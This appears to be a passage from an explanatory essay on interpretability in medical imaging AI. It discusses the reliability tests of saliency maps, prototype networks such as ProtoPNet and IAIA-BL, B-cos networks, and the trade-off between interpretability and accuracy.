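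Both teams also tested the stability of the maps. They compared maps of the same X-ray after retraining the same type of network (repeatability) and after training a different type (reproducibility). In the bone and joint study, the overlap between highlighted areas was 0.43 to 0.55 after retraining and 0.25 to 0.50 between types of network. Two radiologists' boxes overlapped by 0.61 on average. In the chest X-ray study, most methods were less stable than the networks trained to locate disease. Five of the eight methods also failed the weight randomisation test on the collapsed lungs, and two failed it on pneumonia. No method in either study passed every test.

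A map can fail these tests for more than one reason. If it misses the tumour, the method may have misrepresented the network, or the network may not have used the tumour, as with the brain scan and the eyeball. In the second case the map does what the debugging defence requires, but it scores poorly against radiologists' outlines. Likewise, two networks that reach the same diagnosis from different pixels should have different maps. Of the four tests, only the randomisation test assesses the method separately from the network, and even it has the weaknesses described earlier.

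When a map misses the lesion, the map, the network or the diagnosis could be at fault, and a radiologist has no quick way to tell which. Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, also found that a commercial prototype's accuracy dropped on subtly altered X-rays while its maps stayed the same.

### The right region for the wrong reason

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that even when a saliency map highlights the lesion, it doesn't show that the model reached its diagnosis for the right reason. Their example is a heatmap of a chest X-ray that a network had labelled as pneumonia. The hottest area contained the cloudy patch that a doctor would look for, but also part of the heart's border and a blood vessel. The network could have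 used any of these, or a texture produced by the scanner that no doctor would notice.

The doctor naturally assumes that the model used the cloudy patch, because a doctor would have. Ghassemi and colleagues call the difference between what the map shows and what the doctor concludes an interpretability gap, which people fill with their own expectations. Their argument applies Rudin's distinction between where and what to the clinic, and adds that the direction of the error is predictable. A map that highlights the right place will tend to make a doctor more confident in the model, whether or not that confidence is justified.

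They still think explanations, including saliency maps, can help developers study a model's behaviour over many patients, but they object to using them to justify a decision about one patient. For reassurance about individual decisions, they would rely on thorough testing of the model, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to this and six other criticisms. They argue that every technology has ways of failing, that trained users can learn to allow for them, and that a doctor's doubts about one patient can reveal a general fault. They also argue that a hospital can use both testing and explanation, and that an explanation may expose an implausible model before anyone spends money on a clinical trial.

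On images, however, they largely agree with Ghassemi and colleagues. They write that when a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Their best example comes from patient records, where each input, unlike a pixel, has a meaning of its own. If a method singles out a patient's blood glucose, the doctor knows that the model used it, though not how. So the reply defends explanation in medicine well, but its defence of saliency maps in radiology is much weaker.

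In the recent study *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories. They judged that 95 of the maps at least partly matched the expected area, and rated the maps 4.39 out of 5 on average for clinical plausibility. But all 100 maps came from X-rays that the network had labelled correctly, so the review can't show whether the maps look less plausible when the network is wrong, which is when a doctor needs a warning.

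The same review reports that nine of the maps visibly highlighted artefacts. This finding gets less emphasis but is more useful, because the developers can erase the artefact from each of those nine X-rays and run the network again.

### What clinics and regulators ask for

Few studies have measured whether maps help doctors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review from 2026, sorted 14 studies by the strongest evidence each offered for its explanations. Five showed only that the explanations looked plausible, seven measured their quality on the study's own data, and two measured it on outside data. None tested how the explanations affected the people who read mammograms or their work. In one benchmark the review describes, the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell on the lesion 41% of the time.

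The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, though these duties don't apply yet. It also requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to guard against relying on it too much. The Act doesn't prescribe saliency maps, and a map that makes doctors accept wrong diagnoses would serve transparency while making overreliance worse.

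### Which uses survive

Saliency maps can still be a good way to identify possible spurious cues. They work best for a developer who has many images, including some that contain the cue, and who can rerun the model. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class that the suspected cue would favour, because the map for another class may not show the cue. Sorting maps into groups, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, helps find cues that nobody has thought of, if they are visible and tend to appear in the same place.

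The suspicion then needs to be tested on the model itself. Erasing the source tag from a horse image and pasting it onto a car image confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag, which the heatmap had only suggested. The test can also rule out false alarms. If a network doesn't use a hospital tag, removing the tag won't change the diagnosis, however bright the tag was on the map.

A set of maps without suspicious bright spots doesn't show that a model ignores spurious cues, since a cue may be absent from those images, spread across the whole picture, or mixed with the disease. Accuracy at other hospitals is better evidence, and a drop in accuracy revealed the problem with the COVID-19 networks. Doctors also shouldn't treat a bright lesion as confirmation of one patient's diagnosis, because that use requires the most of a saliency map and has the weakest evidence behind it.

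## Models built to show their own reasons

A heatmap that highlights a lesion doesn't show the doctor what the network did there. Rudin would rather replace the network with one whose calculation a person can follow. Her main example for images is ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that compares patches of a new photograph with patches of training photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *This Looks Like That*, which Rudin co-wrote. She credits the lead author, Chaofan Chen, for the husky and flute maps.

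### How ProtoPNet adds up its evidence

ProtoPNet learns a fixed number of prototypes for each class, ten per species in the bird experiments. A prototype is a list of numbers that stands for a small part of a training photograph, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network classifies a new photograph in four steps:

1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers $z$ in each cell.
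2. For each prototype $p$, the network measures the distance to every cell, converts the distances to similarities and keeps the highest one:

$$s_p = \max_z\, \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight that connects the prototype to a class, and adds up the results to get the logit of that class:

$$S_c = \sum_p w_{c,p}\, s_p$$

4. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

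The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of about 3.9, while a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7.

Training pulls at least one cell of each photograph towards a prototype of the correct class and pushes all the photograph's cells away from the prototypes of other classes. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training photograph of its class, so that the prototype can be shown as a picture. Chen and colleagues proved that this replacement can't change a correct label if the label's logit is far enough ahead of the next highest and some other conditions hold. With ten prototypes per class, the lead has to be at least about 14, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions. A last round of training pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, which discourages reasons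 such as "it's a husky because it isn't a malamute".

Suppose a network of this kind has two classes with two prototypes each, and that the weights to the other class have reached zero:

| Prototype | Similarity | Added to "husky" | Added to "malamute" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky's eye | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Husky's muzzle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Malamute's eye | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Malamute's muzzle | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Logit** | | **6** | **4** |

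The network gives "husky" a probability of 88%. A heatmap for "husky" or "malamute" would highlight the same eyes and muzzle, but this network lists the evidence for each label separately. The eyes add 4 points to "husky" and 1 to "malamute", and the muzzle adds 2 to "husky" and 3 to "malamute", so "husky" wins by 6 points to 4. Comparing the two lists gives a contrastive explanation of why the network chose "husky" over "malamute", with no extra method needed.

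The lists also help people notice the errors of Rudin's classifier that is always wrong. If someone swapped the names of the two outputs, the evidence for "malamute" would be pictures of huskies, and anyone who knows the breeds would notice.

ProtoPNet shows a patch of the image, a patch from a training image and a score for their similarity, but it doesn't explain the score. The viewer has to decide whether the patches match in colour, shape or something else. The layers that produce the feature grid are those of a standard black box, such as VGG-16, so only the last step of the calculation is readable.

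### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same convolutional layers, using cropped photographs of 200 bird species:

| Convolutional layers | ProtoPNet | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

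ProtoPNet did better with the two VGG networks and up to 3.5 percentage points worse with the other four. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong black-box model that also used cropped photographs. On uncropped photographs, a combination of ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, compared with 84.1% for the same black-box model. The most accurate network in the comparison reached 86.5%. It shows which parts of the bird it uses but doesn't match them to prototypes.

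The combined model is still a sum of similarities, but it can have 30 prototypes per species and 6,000 in all. A person can check the few largest entries for one photograph but could hardly read the whole model the way they could read a list of three rules. Birds also suit the method well because many species differ in parts that a person can point to.

### The mammography model

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted ProtoPNet to breast cancer in *IAIA-BL*, a paper from Rudin's group. The model looks at a mass that a radiologist has already found. It compares the edge of the mass, called the margin, with 11 prototypes of three kinds: circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct and spiculated (spiky). A short formula then turns the three margin scores into a score for cancer:

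$$\text{malignancy} = -16\,S_{\text{circumscribed}} - 10\,S_{\text{indistinct}} + 6\,S_{\text{spiculated}}$$

The researchers first tried ProtoPNet almost unchanged. It was accurate, but its prototypes matched tissue that had nothing to do with the margin. A network designed to show the evidence behind its labels can still learn to use irrelevant evidence, though in this case the researchers could see that it had. They asked a radiologist to mark the relevant part of the margin on a few images and added a penalty for matches anywhere else. They also averaged each prototype's similarity over the 5% of cells most similar to it, instead of using only the most similar cell.

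The accuracy measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 78 test images, the new model scored 0.951 for margins, and VGG-16 scored 0.947. For cancer, the new model scored 0.84, VGG-16 0.87 and radiologists 0.91. With so few images, these differences could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't establish whether the new model is less accurate.

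In the new model, 94% of the most active pixels lay within the lesion, compared with 45% for Grad-CAM maps of VGG-16, but the penalty had trained the new model to do well on this measure.

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) then tested the same model on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that makes detection software. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, they report these AUCs, with a corrected version of VGG-16:

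| Model | Margins, Duke (original) | Margins, Emory | Margins, iCAD | Cancer, Duke | Cancer, Emory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

One passage of the paper gives the model's cancer score at Emory as 0.84, but the average drop the paper reports is consistent only with 0.74. At a threshold chosen on the Duke images, IAIA-BL and VGG-16 each caught 26 of Emory's 27 cancers, but IAIA-BL wrongly flagged 65 of the 76 benign images and VGG-16 wrongly flagged 43.

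Meanwhile, the share of the model's activity inside the marked region was 100% at Emory and 92% at iCAD. The model was using the right part of the image but often misclassified what was there. Rudin's group had built it to close this gap between locating the relevant region and interpreting it correctly. Moffett and colleagues acknowledge that restricting a model to the relevant region was not enough to make it work at other hospitals. They also note that one radiologist labelled all the Duke margins, while several labelled those elsewhere, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements between radiologists.

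The readable formula does help people catch errors. Moffett and colleagues say that indistinct margins moderately raise the model's estimate of cancer, but the published weight for them is −10, which lowers it. Anyone who has the formula can spot this discrepancy and ask which is right, which they couldn't do by looking at the millions of weights in VGG-16.

Kim, Barnett and colleagues have since extended the approach to all five standard margin types in *Fine Annotation Loss and Top-k Analysis in Interpretable Models for Breast Cancer* (2026).

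### Tests with clinicians

In *A User Interface to Communicate Interpretable AI Decisions to Radiologists*, Ou, Barnett and colleagues tested the mammography model with three readers, all co-authors of the paper. The model's help made no difference to the radiologist's estimates of cancer, improved a computer science student's, and made a physicist's worse when the model was wrong. The readers were also confused when the model gave a low similarity score to a comparison case that looked very much like the new one. Ou and colleagues draw no general conclusions from such a small trial.

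A prototype model for EEG, the recording of electrical activity in the brain, had a larger effect. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) asked eight medical workers who weren't EEG experts to sort 100 recordings into six categories, once with the model and once without. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with the model, and all eight improved.

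Participants saw both the model's predictions and a matching prototype, so the gain may have come entirely from the predictions. A third condition, with predictions but no prototypes, would have shown what the explanation added. The study also used recordings on which experts largely agreed, which leaves out the cases where a doctor most needs to judge whether the model is right.

### When the network and the viewer disagree about similarity

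ProtoPNet's explanation works only if patches that are similar to the network also look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in both directions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*

In one experiment, researchers took bird photographs in which the network correctly matched its prototype of a head to the bird's head. They added noise too faint to see, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a high similarity score, and still gave the correct label. Few people will attack a bird classifier this way, but the experiment shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance.

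The second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of a random half of the species, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. A test photograph's similarity to the best prototype was then much lower without compression than with it, although the two versions look almost the same. The network had learned to use traces of compression, but the matched patches did not show this.

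This counts against Rudin's remark that the "portable" label on X-rays could not have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model. A prototype might well have shown the printed word, but a difference in image quality between hospitals could stay as invisible in a prototype as in a heatmap.

The explanation is true, because the network did add up those similarities, whereas a Grad-CAM map isn't guaranteed to reflect what the network computed. But viewers who can't interpret the similarities still can't learn from them why the label is "husky". The HIVE studies found the same obstacle when they tested people, whose similarity ratings barely agreed with those of prototype networks.

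Researchers have addressed this gap in several ways. Hoffmann and colleagues, who don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, made the network more robust with adversarial training and altered training images, though this lowered its accuracy somewhat. Nauta and colleagues change one visual property at a time to test what a match depends on. They also compare the results for near-identical prototypes of one species to find out whether the second adds anything or repeats the first. Later networks address the gap in their design. According to *OPAL* (2026), LucidPPN separates colour from shape, though it depends on another model to find the parts of the object, and PIP-Net trains its prototypes to stand for consistent, meaningful patches.

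### Where a prototype is

The picture of a prototype, like a saliency map, can suggest that the model used a smaller part of the photograph than it did. Chen and colleagues draw the picture by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and putting a box around the top 5% of values. Each cell nominally covers 32 by 32 pixels, but its value depends on a much larger area because convolutions mix in information from neighbouring cells. A box around a bird's head may therefore mark similarities that also depend on the branch behind it.

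Moffett and colleagues call their model's activation maps faithful, in contrast to Grad-CAM. This is true of the grid of similarities, which the model uses to reach its label, but it isn't established for the pixels, because enlarging the grid assumes that each cell describes only the pixels beneath it. One could test a box by changing the pixels outside it and checking whether the similarity changes.

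### B-cos networks

Another design keeps the heatmap but changes the network so that the map is an exact summary of its calculation. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe it in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*. An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds up the results. A B-cos unit scales the weights to length 1, giving $\hat{w}$, and then shrinks the output if the input and the weights point in different directions:

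$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (\hat{w}\cdot x)\;|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}$$

When $B$ is 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger $B$, the unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so training pushes the weights to look like patterns in the images.

For any one input, the cosine is just a number, so the unit acts as a linear function whose weights depend on that input. A stack of such units is also linear in this sense, and the whole network reduces to one matrix:

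$$S(x) = W(x)\,x$$

Each class has its own row in $W(x)$. Multiplying that row by the image, pixel by pixel, gives a map whose values add up exactly to the class's score. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to networks that process graphs, notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way. But the resulting weights generally don't look like anything recognizable, because nothing in a ReLU network pushes them to align with the input.

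B-cos maps avoid some of the faults of saliency maps. No backward rule deletes negative evidence, so nothing forces the maps to look the same for every label. Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which penalises evidence shared across classes that softmax would ignore. The network also receives each colour together with its opposite, so a program can display the weights in colour. A viewer then sees a pattern rather than just a bright region, which gives some indication of what the network responded to as well as where.

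Böhle and colleagues tested B-cos maps on grids of photographs from different classes, measuring how much of each label's positive evidence fell on the photograph of that class. They report that the maps did better than post hoc methods on every type of network they tried. But each class appears in a different part of the grid, so the test doesn't show whether a map can distinguish the evidence for "husky" from the evidence for "malamute" on one dog.

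An exact summary can also mislead about what would happen if the image changed. Suppose a B-cos unit has $B = 2$, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The input has length 5, so its cosine with the weights is 3/5 = 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The effective weights for this input are (0.6, 0), so the map assigns 1.8 to the first component and 0 to the second. But setting the second component to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The map's scores correctly sum to the original output, but they don't show that the second component was lowering the output. The matrix $W(x)$ is exact only for the image it came from, and the map doesn't show how $W(x)$ changes with the image.

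In vision transformers, this missing part includes attention, because the summary takes the attention weights as given even though the network computes them from the same image. Böhle and colleagues also acknowledge that their transformers' maps are incomplete, because part of the output comes from the numbers that encode each patch's position. They found that this did not harm the maps in practice, and they leave a cleaner design to future work.

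B-cos networks largely avoid giving the same map for many labels, and their maps match the network's calculation. But one number per pixel still can't show how the network combines its inputs.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, but her best evidence comes from tabular data. We can conclude little about images from it, because an image classifier must first learn its features from pixels, and the networks that do this best are opaque.

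The evidence on images is mixed about whether these models are less accurate. The EEG model was significantly more accurate than the black box it was compared with, but it started from that black box's trained weights, so it depended partly on the model it was meant to replace. The strongest B-cos networks exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet, which Böhle and colleagues describe as similar to ordinary networks. But when they raised $B$ from 1.25 to 2.5 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the maps located objects better while accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.4%.

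Another model from Rudin's group had a measurable cost. Mirai is a black box that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from mammograms. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, suspected that it relies on differences between the left and right breast, and built a simpler model that uses only those. On screening data from 81,824 patients, they found:

| Prediction | AsymMirai | Mirai |
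|---|---|---|
| Cancer within 1 year (AUC) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cancer within 5 years (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Both differences are statistically significant. The simpler model still captured most of Mirai's predictive power with an idea that a radiologist can check, and it gave a clue to how Mirai works. Whether these benefits justify the loss of 0.05 depends on how the clinic uses the score. A doctor who can reject a poorly founded warning might make up for the loss, but the study compared the models without doctors.

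Part of the dispute is over which models to compare. Researchers usually compare an interpretable network with a black box that has the same convolutional layers, which isolates the effect of the design. But a hospital can choose any model available to it, and the best one may have a different design and far more training data. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 points behind black boxes with the same convolutional layers, but on uncropped bird images even the combination was almost 6 points behind the best network of any kind.

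### Prototypes on large transformers

Researchers have applied these designs to newer networks. *ProtoMask* (2025) lists two models, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT, that put prototypes on top of vision transformers, and Rudin and Chen co-authored ProtoViT. Early tests used birds and cars, but *ProtoQuant* (2026) also addresses general photographs. *DisParQ* (2026) applies part concepts to vision foundation models, large networks trained once and reused for many tasks.

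Scaling up in this way makes an old limitation more serious. A transformer with a prototype layer still ends in a sum that people can read, but a larger share of the computation happens before that sum. The explanation can describe the last layer exactly without showing how hundreds of millions of weights produced a high similarity score for two patches.

Some recent methods give up on replacing the network at all. *OPAL* describes two that add prototypes to a finished classifier without changing its predictions. One of them, EPIC, rearranges the network's final features $z$ with an invertible matrix $U$, and a classifier with weights $V$ can undo the rearrangement exactly:

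$$Vz = (VU^{-1})(Uz)$$

The logits stay the same, but the new features $Uz$ may be easier to match with pictures. This is a post hoc explanation by Rudin's definition because it comes after training. But at least for the last layer, it avoids her objection that such an explanation must compute something different from the model. Her sharp distinction between explaining a black box and building an interpretable model is less clear here.

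Rudin's proposed ban would cover black boxes that have an equally accurate interpretable alternative. If, as she says, nobody knows what it would mean for a large language model to be interpretable, then no such alternative can be identified and the ban wouldn't apply. It could still apply to a large transformer used for a single task. A hospital that wants to classify breast masses doesn't need a general-purpose model, so it can train an interpretable network for that task and compare the two models' accuracy.

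Her weaker policy, which asks organisations to report this kind of comparison, has held up better than the ban as the technology has changed. The experience at Emory suggests that it should also ask them to test both models on data from somewhere else.
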